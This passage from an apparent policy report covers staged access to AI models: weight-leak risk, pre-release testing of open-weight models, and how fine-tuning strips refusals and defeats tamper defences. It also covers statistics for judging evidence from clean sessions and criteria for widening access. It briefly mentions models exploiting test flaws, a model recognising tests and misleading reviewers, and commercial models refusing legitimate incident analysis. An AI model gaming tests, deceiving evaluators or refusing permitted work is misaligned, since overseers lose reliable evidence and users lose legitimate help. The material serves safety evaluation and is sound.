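Real laboratories also differ in how likely they are to leak the weights, and this can matter more. If 49 of them have a 0.1% chance of a leak and one has a 30% chance, the average is only 0.7%, but the chance of at least one leak is 33%. An attacker who can choose a target will look for the careless laboratory. A developer should therefore inspect every recipient and refuse the weakest, however secure the others are.

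### Bringing researchers to the weights

The developer can avoid most of this by letting researchers work on-site with a copy it already holds. They can run their own code on the developer's machines, inside an isolated system, and take away only results that staff have checked. This allows almost everything in the CSET table except tests on other hardware. But few people can visit at once, visits may last days instead of months, and the developer can see what the researchers are doing.

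Hosted access suits more people and longer projects. But the host has to decide in advance which operations to allow, and an outside connection gives attackers a possible route to the weights. If opening its systems to outside researchers, on-site or remotely, raised the developer's own yearly chance of a leak from 1% to 3%, the increase would still be much smaller than that from giving copies to 50 new holders.

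Researchers who need independence from the developer could share one extra copy of the weights at a secure national laboratory. This would add one holder instead of 50, and the developer could require the laboratory to match its own level of security.

Many laboratories lack the hardware to run a copy of a large model. Most of the models in CSET's sample had between 7 billion and 70 billion parameters and could run on one graphics processor (GPU) or a small cluster. But Inkling has 975 billion parameters, and the full-precision version needs 16 of Nvidia's H200 GPUs or eight of its newer B300s, according to Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026).

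Private copies make sense in two situations. One is when the data can't leave the laboratory, as with patient records, and the laboratory can protect the weights as well as the developer does. The other is when the developer has already decided to publish the weights within a few weeks. A leak would then do little harm, unless the early users were supposed to find problems that could have stopped the release.

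### What changes when anyone can download

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the concern is the worst that anyone could do with them, rather than who might leak them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. When users found in April 2025 that an update had made the hosted model GPT-4o flatter them excessively, OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do this for gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two open models it released that August. People download that model from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. People have also shared thousands of open text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

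In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude that capability tests should have a lower alarm threshold for a model whose weights will be published, because publication can't be undone. The safety organisation Concordia AI developed the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes strong models itself, so it doesn't come from opponents of open release.

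Tse and colleagues also argue that the largest open models mainly help well-resourced attackers, because running and fine-tuning them takes so much hardware. That hardware barrier may not last. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) gives a release date of 30 July, 15 days after Inkling's. The smaller model has less than a third of Inkling's parameters but scores 40% on a combined index of benchmarks, compared with Inkling's 41%. A compressed version runs on a single B300 GPU.

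### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as possible. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who has strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing time but can't build such a model from scratch. The researchers simulated this attacker in two ways.

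First, they used reinforcement learning to remove the model's refusals, rewarding it for complying with harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities.

Next, they tried to make it better at dangerous tasks. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser, answer specialist questions, and find mistakes that another model had inserted into laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

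They compared the results with o3's, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

- **Biology:** The trained model beat o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and did worse on the other three. On tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it was about level with o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1, an open model.
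- **Cybersecurity:** Training made little difference. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

OpenAI published the weights after concluding that the release might add slightly to the biological abilities of open models but would not advance them much.

This is a good design because it tests what an attacker could turn the model into. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same dangerous training, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead. But they used fairly small datasets and simple tools, and they didn't add back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, so a determined attacker might do better. Most of the tests used harmless substitute tasks, such as finding out why a laboratory procedure failed, and nobody knows exactly how scores on them translate into help with a weapon.

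The study also couldn't test methods that didn't exist yet. Anyone with a copy of gpt-oss can now train it on the answers of much stronger models or connect it to better tools. If OpenAI only hosted gpt-oss, it could repeat the study every few months and act on the result. Publishing the weights was permanent, so OpenAI had to decide based on the August 2025 estimate.

### How Thinking Machines tested Inkling

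Thinking Machines used three kinds of tests before it published Inkling.

**Internal tests** covered weapons and cyberattacks, many other kinds of misuse, and harmful prompts in text, images and audio, paired with harmless look-alikes in 17 languages. Four organisations with early access ran the **external tests**. FAR.AI tried to get the model to help with weapons and cyberattacks, Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage, Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules, and Handshake AI examined conversations with vulnerable users. The **fine-tuning study**, described earlier, found that versions trained not to refuse gave no new dangerous help.

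Thinking Machines concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. The external tests are the best part of its evidence, because four groups with different specialities looked for different problems. But the company's account of the tests and its model cards give no scores for weapons, cyberattacks or the fine-tuning study, so outsiders can't judge how close the results were.

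The fine-tuning study was also narrower than OpenAI's. It removed refusals, which shows what Inkling can already do. OpenAI also tried to train gpt-oss in new dangerous skills, and Thinking Machines describes no such attempt. The narrower study may have been enough, because Inkling is well behind the frontier and stronger open models were already available.

The model cards do give refusal scores. Inkling scored 98.6% and Inkling-Small 98.4% on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, and 78.0% and 71.6% on the harder adversarial part of another test, FORTRESS. Thinking Machines acknowledges that role-play and indirect wording sometimes get past the refusals. It recommends adding filters, but an attacker can leave them out.

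### Training refusals to survive tampering

Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove, for example by attacking the model during training so it learns to withstand the attacks. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open models, including five versions of a Llama 3 model that other teams had hardened in different ways. It tried nine attacks on each model, with 40 combinations of settings per attack. It excluded any result where the model lost more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge test, since an attacker gains little from a broken model.

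They scored the answers with StrongREJECT, where 0 is a refusal or a useless answer and 1 is a specific and convincing harmful one. Inkling's model card uses the opposite direction. At least one attack pushed every model, including all five hardened versions, above 0.74.

Hossain and colleagues also cite a review that helps explain why such defences look better when first published. Inventors often report that their defences withstand thousands or even tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but outside teams have broken the best of them within several hundred. A defence can look strong simply because its inventors tried few attack settings. A developer that relies on one when deciding whether to publish weights should first pay an independent team to try to break it.

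### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers can keep a model from learning dangerous material instead of teaching it to refuse. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For some, they first removed documents containing terms linked to biological threats from the training data. Their strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents used in the main stage of training. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered ones on questions about risky biology, but about as well on unrelated subjects.

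The filtered models then withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, over ten times more than models protected by later training withstood. But they could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt, as a search tool would. Adding circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's processing of harmful material, fixed that problem, but no defence withstood attackers who combined fine-tuning with information in the prompt.

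*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the computing cost of one such ten-thousand-step attack at about $50. The paper also tests models that work with protein sequences instead of ordinary language, which matter here because developers usually publish their weights. Filtering viral proteins out of the training data made these models worse at predicting how mutations affect viruses. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters.

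OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss had even less effect. The company roughly halved the text from several biology datasets, but gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a comparable model trained without this reduction. A model may still learn a fact it reads half as often, so halving the data is very different from removing it. Casper and colleagues suggest that a filter's details matter a great deal and note that companies seldom publish them.

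A developer that filters its web pages may also reintroduce some of the knowledge it removed if it then trains on an unfiltered model's answers. Axios reported that Thinking Machines used data generated by open models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of Inkling's training.

### Making knowledge harder to restore

Newer methods do better by some measures. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens about medicine rather than whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They report that this slowed their largest model's learning of medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would.

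Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and trained models to be bad at medicine. Most of the time, they trained on filtered text as usual. After every 50 steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on medical text, which made the model's predictions of that text worse. In simplified form, the two kinds of step are:

usual step: new weights = old weights − *η* × gradient of the loss on allowed text

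suppression step: new weights = old weights + *c* × *η* × gradient of the loss on medical text

Here *η* is the size of an ordinary step and *c* sets the strength of the suppression. They then measured how much medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives their results for models with about a billion parameters.

| Protection | Medical text needed to undo it | Compared with filtering documents |
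|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million tokens | 1× |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning after training | 0.15 million tokens | 1.5× |
| Filtering tokens | 0.23 million tokens | 2.2× |
| Filtering documents and suppressing during training | 2.09 million tokens | 20× |

The improvement is impressive, and it grew with model size, from threefold in the smallest model to twentyfold. But 2.09 million tokens is only roughly the length of twenty novels, and a modern GPU could train a model of this size on that much text in less than a minute. Token filtering slowed learning 7,000-fold, yet undoing it in this test took only 0.23 million tokens, so a model can start out very ignorant and still learn quickly.

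Undoing the protection might cost more in a much larger model. In all four model sizes that Glarou and Jaggi tested, it took about 0.01% to 0.02% as much text as the original training. If the lower figure also held for a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations, far more than any of theirs, the attack would take 10<sup>21</sup> operations and cost about $3,400 at the prices that Maiwald and colleagues use. This extrapolation is very uncertain, but a serious criminal group could afford the attack even at ten times that cost.

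These prices exclude the cost of finding the right text. Medical papers and protein sequences are public, so the researchers could get them easily, but an attacker might struggle to find accurate, detailed material on a particular weapon. Filtering probably works best for dangerous knowledge that appears in only a few hard-to-find documents. It is less promising for cyberattacks, because knowledge that helps people attack a system often helps others defend it too.

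Before relying on any filter, a developer should attack the exact model it plans to publish, using fine-tuning and a search tool together. It should then report how many steps the attack took and how much it cost.

### Publishing part of a model

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) offer a way to publish weights without giving everyone the same abilities. They add small modules to a model and train each one on a single sensitive subject, such as virology or cybersecurity. Taking a module out removes most of the model's ability in that subject and leaves its other abilities largely intact. One training run can therefore replace several runs on differently filtered data. They tested the method on models with up to 5 billion parameters.

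A developer could publish the model without its virology module and run the complete version on its own servers for vetted researchers. With the module removed, the model resisted fine-tuning on about half a million tokens roughly as well as filtered models did. As with filtered models, though, Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with much more data or computing power to recover some of the missing ability.

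The module would also need careful protection, because anyone who stole it could add it to the published model. In an experiment with an 800-million-parameter model, each module had 49 million parameters, or about 100 megabytes at two bytes per parameter. A file that small would be much easier to smuggle out than a whole model.

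## Judging how much the evidence supports

Before publishing weights, OpenAI and Thinking Machines both measured what their models could do once someone had trained away the refusals. A developer that hosts its model needs that evidence too, and can gather more by attacking its own safeguards and studying how people have used the access they already have.

### Three kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it helps the developer find out | Why a dangerous model might look safe |
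|---|---|---|
| Capability tests without safeguards | What harm the model could help with if nothing restrained it | The testers lacked the time, tools or skill to get the most out of it |
| Stress tests of safeguards | How much effort it takes to get past the refusals, filters and monitoring | Real attackers are stronger than the testers |
| Record of use at the current tier | What these users and the model have done so far | Nobody noticed the incidents, or these users had no wish to cause any |

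The capability tests determine how much the other evidence matters. If a model can't help with a cyberattack even without safeguards, a weak filter does little harm. If it can, the case for wider access depends on the safeguards and the users. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to state which kind of claim they are testing. The distinction matters because a refusal is a success in a safeguard test, but in a capability test it hides what the model can do.

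How much a stress test shows about a model's safeguards depends on how capable the attackers are. OpenAI reports that UK AISI's experts found a single attack on GPT-5.5's safeguards that worked across the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. The experts had built their own software to strengthen the attack. Testers who only typed in prompts might have missed it and reported that the safeguards were strong.

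When a medical trial reports no harms, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells readers to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for them, and how many patients they studied for how long. A developer should ask the same about its monitoring when judging a model's record of use. If staff notice only half of all incidents, the true rate could be twice the recorded rate.

### Why a clean record doesn't carry over to the next tier

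Users who can only query a model can't train its refusals away, so even a year without incident is no evidence of how the model would behave after fine-tuning. More generally, Kaur (2026) shows mathematically in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a clean result on one mix of inputs puts no limit on the rate of harm in a different mix, unless something links the two. Harmful inputs that are almost absent from the first mix might be common in the second.

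Researchers who kept their accounts secure and reported problems promptly at one tier will probably continue to do so at the next. Their record therefore helps the developer decide whom to admit, but not predict how the model will behave after someone has changed its weights.

Even a small change in what a model can do may undermine old evidence. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, reanalysed a published test in which two Gemini 1.0 models each failed all ten attempts at every stage of a four-stage task. But a model that succeeded 8.8% of the time at each stage would have a 2.5% chance of failing all 40 attempts, so the test can't confidently rule out that success rate.

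The implication for the whole task depends on whether the model loses its progress when it fails. If every failure sends the model back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, which has a chance of about 6 in 100,000. The clean record then supports the claim that the model has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 169 attempts, or 185 with a computer-assisted proof. If the model keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes in total, and the same record supports that claim for only 10 attempts. A developer could therefore lose most of the reassurance from this test by letting its agents save their progress, even if the model's weights stay the same.

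These figures also depend on the assumption that the model does no better in real use than it did from the testers' prepared starting points. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the test can't be used to check this.

### Testing with more power than users will have

The developer can get better evidence by giving a few testers the next tier of access before anyone else has it. It might also learn about the current tier from those tests, if a model that withstands modification also withstands clever prompts. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether resistance to one predicts resistance to the other in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*.

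The researchers started with a version of Llama 3 that has 8 billion parameters and used eight methods to remove its knowledge of dangerous biology. They saved eight versions from each method during training and added one model published by another team, for a total of 65 models. Then they tried to recover the knowledge with 11 kinds of attack, including five that changed only the prompt and six that changed the model's activations or weights.

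Testing a model only with prompts can wrongly suggest that it has lost knowledge. In the test of the forgetting method with the best overall score, the original model answered 70% of the biology questions correctly. After treatment it scored 26%, about what guessing would achieve. The best prompt attack raised this only to 28%, but the best modification to the model raised it to 66%.

Fine-tuning usually gave a cautious estimate of what prompts could achieve. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of five prompt attacks. UK AISI then supplied prompt attacks that most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning did at least as well as these on 60 of the 65 models. Modification tests also improved predictions of the worst that prompts could do, raising the correlation between predicted and actual results from 0.77 to 0.83.

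Nearly all of the 65 models came from applying eight methods to one small model, so the evidence is less extensive than it may appear. A parallel experiment on nine models, most of them trained to refuse harmful requests, also found that fine-tuning usually beat prompting, but nine models were too few to show whether fine-tuning results reliably predicted prompting results. In five of the 65 cases, UK AISI's prompts beat fine-tuning. A developer can therefore treat a fine-tuning result as a cautious estimate of what prompts might achieve, but not as a guaranteed upper limit.

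If a model withstands serious attempts to modify it, that is good evidence that it will also withstand prompts, but the reverse inference is weak. A developer should not require a model to pass a modification test without any failures before offering query access, because every forgetting method failed to some degree, and the one that held up best left the model less able to write fluently. A model that is unsafe to fine-tune may still be safe enough to query behind good filters.

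### What 3,000 clean sessions rule out

A record of use can support a numerical claim about the tier it came from. Suppose each session has the same unknown chance *p* of an incident, and the sessions are independent. The chance that *n* sessions all pass without incident is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound on the incident rate:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

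Medical researchers use the same formula for small trials, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* explains. After 3,000 sessions without an incident, the upper bound on the incident rate is 0.1%. The true rate may be zero, but the record is also compatible with about 1,000 incidents in a million sessions. A developer that moves from thousands of sessions to millions could therefore see many incidents without being unlucky.

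*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed framework for authorising AI systems, gives 29, 299 and 2,995 as the numbers of clean trials needed to bound the failure rate at 10%, 1% and 0.1%. A bound of one in a million would take about three million trials, so counting clean sessions is impractical for rare catastrophes. Kaur recommends that developers admit this and rely on other evidence instead of enlarging the test.

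### When sessions are not independent

One researcher's sessions tend to resemble each other, because the same person brings the same skills, interests and habits. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance. At 0, a researcher's sessions are no more alike than those of different people, and at 1 they all turn out the same way. If each researcher contributes *m* sessions, a common correction is

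effective sample = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

If the 3,000 sessions came from 30 researchers with 100 each, and the correlation between sessions from the same researcher (ρ) is 0.1, the effective sample is 3,000 / 10.9, or about 275. The upper bound on the incident rate then rises from 0.1% to 1.1%. At that upper bound, a million sessions would produce about 11,000 incidents.

Kaur warns that this correction is only a rough guide and prefers a beta-binomial model, which lets each researcher have their own incident rate. With the same numbers, that model gives a bound of about 0.4%. Under both methods, the record is weaker evidence than it first appeared, and the developer should probably plan on the higher figure. The developer can't estimate ρ from a record with no incidents, since it has no variation to measure, but might instead check whether filters flag some researchers' requests much more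 often than others'.

Recruiting more researchers helps more than adding sessions for the same researchers. If the same 3,000 sessions are spread across 300 researchers, with 10 sessions each, the simple correction gives an effective sample of about 1,580 and a bound of 0.19%.

Expert attacks need even more careful counting. According to Kaur, someone who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last reply, has run one trial. But one trial can provide strong evidence. Suppose a red team (a group hired to attack the model) breaks 90% of dangerous models and raises a false alarm on 10% of acceptable ones. A failed attack is then nine times as likely on an acceptable model as on a dangerous one. If the false alarm rate were 85%, it would be only 1.5 times as likely. Developers should therefore try their attacks on both a model known to be dangerous and one believed to be safe.

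### Looking at the record too often

The simple bound assumes that the developer chose the number of sessions in advance. Suppose the true incident rate is just above 0.1%, and the developer will widen access as soon as the bound falls to 0.1%. The developer has a 5% chance of seeing no incidents in 3,000 sessions and wrongly widening access. If the developer would also extend the stage after one incident to about 4,750 sessions, where a single incident gives the same bound, the total chance of wrongly widening access rises to about 7.6%. Further extensions raise that chance more.

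*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a bound on the chance that the next session will reveal a kind of failure nobody has seen before. The bound stays valid no matter when the developer stops testing. It is useful when a developer has fixed the failures it found and wants to know what remains.

The method builds on an estimate statisticians use for undiscovered species. If 12 of 3,000 sessions each showed a kind of failure seen in no other session, the estimated chance of a new kind in the next session is 12 / 3,000, or 0.4%. In tests on records of real coding agents, the new method gave tighter bounds than the older estimate, even when the older one wasn't adjusted for checking the results repeatedly. But the sessions must resemble the use the developer plans to allow, or differ from it in a known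 way, so the method can't use records of queries to estimate the chance of new failures under fine-tuning.

### Four reviews and one wrong pass

Suppose four independent reviews each have a 5% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95<sup>4</sup> ≈ 18.5%

The chance that at least one of four reviews wrongly passes a dangerous model is the relevant figure when one pass is enough, for example if a developer commissions four reviews of a model and publishes only the one it likes best. It also applies when four dangerous models get one review each and a single mistake would lead to the release of one.

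If the same model must pass all four reviews, the danger is missed only when all four are wrong. The chance of that is 0.05<sup>4</sup>, about 6 in a million, so the same reviews provide far more protection under this rule.

However, the reviewers' errors may not be independent. A model that recognises tests could mislead all four reviewers, and so could a flaw in software they share. Srivastava recommends using limits that hold however the errors are related. If each reviewer has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all four are wrong could be as high as 5%, and the chance that at least one is wrong is between 5% and 20%. Requiring all four reviews to pass is at least as safe as requiring one particular review to pass, but it may be no safer. Reviewers who use different methods and tools are more useful than extra reviewers who repeat the same tests.

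Requiring a model to pass every review also delays some safe models. If each of four reviews wrongly fails a safe model 10% of the time, independently of the others, about 34% of safe models will fail at least one.

### Short windows and changing versions

Outside evaluators often get much less than the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists about a week for most of METR's work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two weeks for its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and eight days for SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5. Longer windows are possible, since METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a four-week assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

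Charnock and colleagues explain that evaluators who have one to three weeks can often find only obvious weaknesses. These evaluators can run existing tests, but they usually lack the time to design new ones, build the tools a model needs for long tasks, or repeat a test that broke. If they find nothing in a week, the developer has learned mainly that the model has no obvious flaw.

In a longer window, the developer may keep changing the model, so the findings may not apply to the version it releases. Even in the short window for Claude Sonnet 4.5, UK AISI tested an early snapshot, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Outside testers shared their initial findings so that Anthropic could try to reproduce them on both the snapshots and the final versions. That is a sensible compromise, but it leaves the developer to check whether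 the findings still hold. A developer could also freeze a nearly final version for the long evaluation, then let the evaluators repeat their most important tests on the released version.

The record of use has the same weakness. If 3,000 clean sessions are split equally among three versions of a model, only 1,000 involve the current one. Unless the developer can show that the changes didn't matter, the bound for that version is 0.3%.

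### Weak elicitation and later tools

Elicitation means drawing out the most a model can do. How much testers draw out depends on how many tokens they let the model use and on the software around it, which can give it tools, store its progress and let it retry failed steps. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim without these details is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

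A larger token budget can greatly improve a model's performance. UK AISI reports that models needed a budget of at least 30 million tokens to complete one of its simulated cyberattacks, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In another of its evaluations, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and scores were still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI recommends describing a score that is still rising as a lower bound, since the testers haven't found where it levels off.

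UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes a similar pattern across seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each time testers multiplied the computing budget by a given factor, performance rose by roughly the same amount, with no sign of levelling off.

A low success rate isn't necessarily reassuring, because an attacker can keep trying. If an attack works 5% of the time and each attempt costs $20 (invented figures), a success costs $400 on average. A test is also less informative when a model solves nearly every task. UK AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in its narrow cyber suite, so the suite could no longer establish an upper limit on their abilities.

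Tests can also overstate what a model can do. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours, then lowered the estimate to about 6 hours after reviewers excluded successes in which the model had exploited flaws in the test.

As with gpt-oss, better tools may also become available after the developer decides. Even without them, if the price of tokens halves every year, an attacker with a fixed budget can buy four times as many tokens after two years.

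### What goes unreported

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that outsiders who rely on public reports can't tell whether a company softened or withheld bad findings. Even honest reports often omit numbers that readers need. Kaur looked at nine public safety disclosures from AI developers and found only one result with both an exact count of harmful outcomes and an exact number of trials. None of the disclosures reported how closely related the trials were.

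In one of Kaur's examples, Anthropic reported problems on four of 328 prompts given to Claude 2, but it had collected five answers to each. Readers can work out the share of prompts that caused problems, but not the share of answers, which is closer to what users would experience.

Developers could prevent much of this by registering each test and its pass mark before it starts, then reporting every result, including those from abandoned tests. When some details have to stay secret, evaluators can disclose whether the omissions affect their conclusions. METR, for example, stated that, except where noted in its report, it had not removed any information provided by the participating companies that was important to its conclusions.

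### When evidence expires

A sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers change models and the software around them, and users change their behaviour. Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically if an important condition is no longer met.

Srivastava proposes a way to do this without repeating every test after every update. For each piece of evidence, the developer records the exact system tested, a date for review and the parts of the system on which the result depends. When one of those parts changes, the developer consults a table like this:

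| How much the evidence depends on the changed part | Tiny change | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Discard |
| Moderately | Keep | Review | Retest |
| Slightly | Keep | Keep | Review |

A major model update would invalidate earlier tests of the model's ability to write malware, but it might not affect a test showing that the server rejects downloads above a certain size. The server enforces that limit whatever the model does.

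Nobody has yet tested whether this scheme improves decisions, and the table's entries are only suggested defaults. Srivastava acknowledges that the scheme doesn't account for many tiny changes adding up, so a developer should also limit the number of such changes between full tests. Events outside the system, such as the release of a better tool for running agents, need their own triggers.

### A checklist for grading the evidence

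A developer can apply these questions to each claim it wants to make, such as "fewer than one in 1,000 fine-tuning jobs by vetted researchers will produce a model that gives dangerous help".

1. Did the developer write down the claim before testing, including the access tier, the users and the highest incident rate it would tolerate?
2. Did the testers have at least the powers that those users will have?
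3. Could the tests have found the danger? Testers should have succeeded on a model known to be dangerous, and monitoring staff should have caught incidents that someone planted.
4. Did the testers examine the version and safeguards that users will get, or show that the differences don't matter?
5. Does the calculation allow for related sessions, count each expert campaign as one trial and give an upper bound?
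6. Had the results levelled off before the testers ran out of time and budget?
7. Has the developer reported every test, including failed and abandoned ones?
8. Did people outside the team that built the model produce or check the evidence, using methods unlikely to fail together?

**Refuted:** Sound evidence contradicts the claim, however many other tests the model passed.

A claim is **unresolved** if the answer to any of questions 1 to 4 is no, or if the upper bound is above the rate the developer said it would tolerate. The developer should not treat an unresolved claim as a sign of safety.

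A claim is **supported with limits** if the answers to questions 1 to 4 are yes but at least one other answer is no. The developer should then narrow the claim or allow a larger margin for error.

**Well supported:** All eight answers are yes, for the stated users, version and period.

The evidence has expired, and the claim returns to unresolved, if any of these things happens:

- The review date passes without a review.
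- The developer makes a major change to something on which the evidence critically depends, or many small changes that might together have the same effect.
- The users gain new powers, or a different kind of user joins them.
- Someone gets substantially more out of this model, or a similar one, with a new tool or a larger budget.
- Staff discover that the monitoring was not working while they collected the record.

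## Setting the criteria for moving up, holding and moving back

Suppose a developer has good evidence that fewer than one session in 1,000 will cause an incident. Whether that is low enough to widen access depends on how much harm an incident would do, what researchers would gain from the new tier, and whether attackers could do the same harm with a model they already have. The developer has to turn these judgements into a criterion for moving up that someone can check.

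### A ceiling on capability

The simplest criterion is to open a tier only if the model couldn't do serious harm even without its safeguards. This assumes that testers can find out how capable the model is, and that capability largely determines how much harm wider access would do.

The first assumption is unreliable, but a developer can allow for that. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European rules, staff treat the result of a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. OpenAI has also treated some models as having crossed a threshold when it had no direct evidence that they had but couldn't rule it out.

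The second assumption is weaker. Commey points out that two equally capable models can warrant different decisions if attackers already have a substitute for one, or if defenders can respond to one faster.

A strict ceiling would also rule out too much in the hosted tiers. In September 2026, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model had reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI then required stronger safeguards for release. Under a strict ceiling, nobody outside the company could have used the model. A ceiling suits weights better, because it doesn't depend on safeguards that users can remove.

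### Safeguards that hold against the next tier's powers

A developer can instead require its safeguards to withstand testers who have the powers of the next tier. For the hosted tiers, this provides evidence of whether the safeguards would hold if access were widened. OpenAI has a related rule for deployment. If the risk that remains after safeguards is unacceptable, the company doesn't deploy the model until further measures have reduced that risk.

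Releasing weights is the difficult case because, as Tse and colleagues note, safety training is the only safeguard that still applies after publication, and no developer has yet made it survive determined fine-tuning. Taken literally, the criterion would rule out releasing the weights of any model that is dangerous without its refusals. Commey replies that removable safeguards still deter casual users, but Tse and colleagues point out that casual users can download a version from which someone more skilled has removed the safeguards. Any deterrent effect will probably fade as such versions spread.

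Safeguards can also block legitimate requests. When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 attack on its systems, its staff tried to use commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attacker events, but the models refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. The team finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open model running on its own machines. Commey warns that this is one incident with unnamed providers, so it doesn't show how often such refusals happen. It is still a good reason to set separate limits on the dangerous requests that safeguards let through and the legitimate requests they block.

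### Marginal risk and its ratchet

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to that already posed by other available models and tools. Developers that use it as a criterion argue that withholding a model protects nobody if attackers can already download an equally dangerous one. Thinking Machines relied mainly on this argument when it published Inkling.

The result depends heavily on what the model is compared with. Tse and colleagues recommend comparing an open model with existing tools and with proprietary models. However, if a hosted model refuses dangerous requests and its provider reports suspicious accounts, it is a poor substitute for an attacker who could otherwise use weights without those safeguards. A developer should compare what attackers could get from each model after doing their best to defeat its safeguards.

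Some public models are also too large for most people to run. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips). That is feasible for a state agency but probably not for a lone criminal, so a new model with the same abilities that ran on one chip would add a good deal of risk. Thinking Machines accepted this point. It called a finding that a model doesn't advance the frontier of dangerous abilities "important but not sufficient", and also considered whether Inkling would make existing dangerous abilities easier to use.

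If developers compare each new open model only with the best one already public, small increases in risk can add up to a large one, even when every comparison is accurate. Suppose the rule lets each new model be up to 5% more useful to attackers than the best public one (an illustrative figure). If every release uses the full allowance, the best open model will be 63% more useful to attackers after ten releases and more than two and a half times as useful after twenty, without anyone having decided that the total increase was acceptable. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases can compound in this way, but their own framework is partly exposed to the problem because it asks for lighter measures when a model is well below the closed frontier. As the frontier advances, a model that would once have needed the most intensive testing could qualify for the lightest.

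Supporters of judging releases by marginal risk can reply that a developer is responsible only for what its own decision changes. Refusing to publish the twentieth model wouldn't remove the other nineteen, and defences may have improved in the meantime. This is mostly right for a single decision, but it leaves out that publishing a model also makes the next release easier to justify.

The argument also fails when developers apply it to models that aren't public yet. If two companies hold similar models and each assumes that the other will publish, both can conclude that their own release adds nothing, and both publish. A developer should therefore count only models whose weights people can already download.

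A fixed baseline can slow the gradual rise in accepted risk that occurs when each new model is compared only with those already released. OpenAI's middle risk tier for biological and chemical weapons covers models that give novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. The release of other dangerous models in 2025 therefore doesn't exempt a new model from that tier. But if other companies' releases have already used up the acceptable total risk, a fixed limit would stop a developer from publishing a model that adds none. Marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what is already available, should therefore count in the decision about one release, while growth in total risk since a fixed date should trigger a review of the rule itself and of the defences outside the company.

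### Ready defences, elapsed time and a clean record

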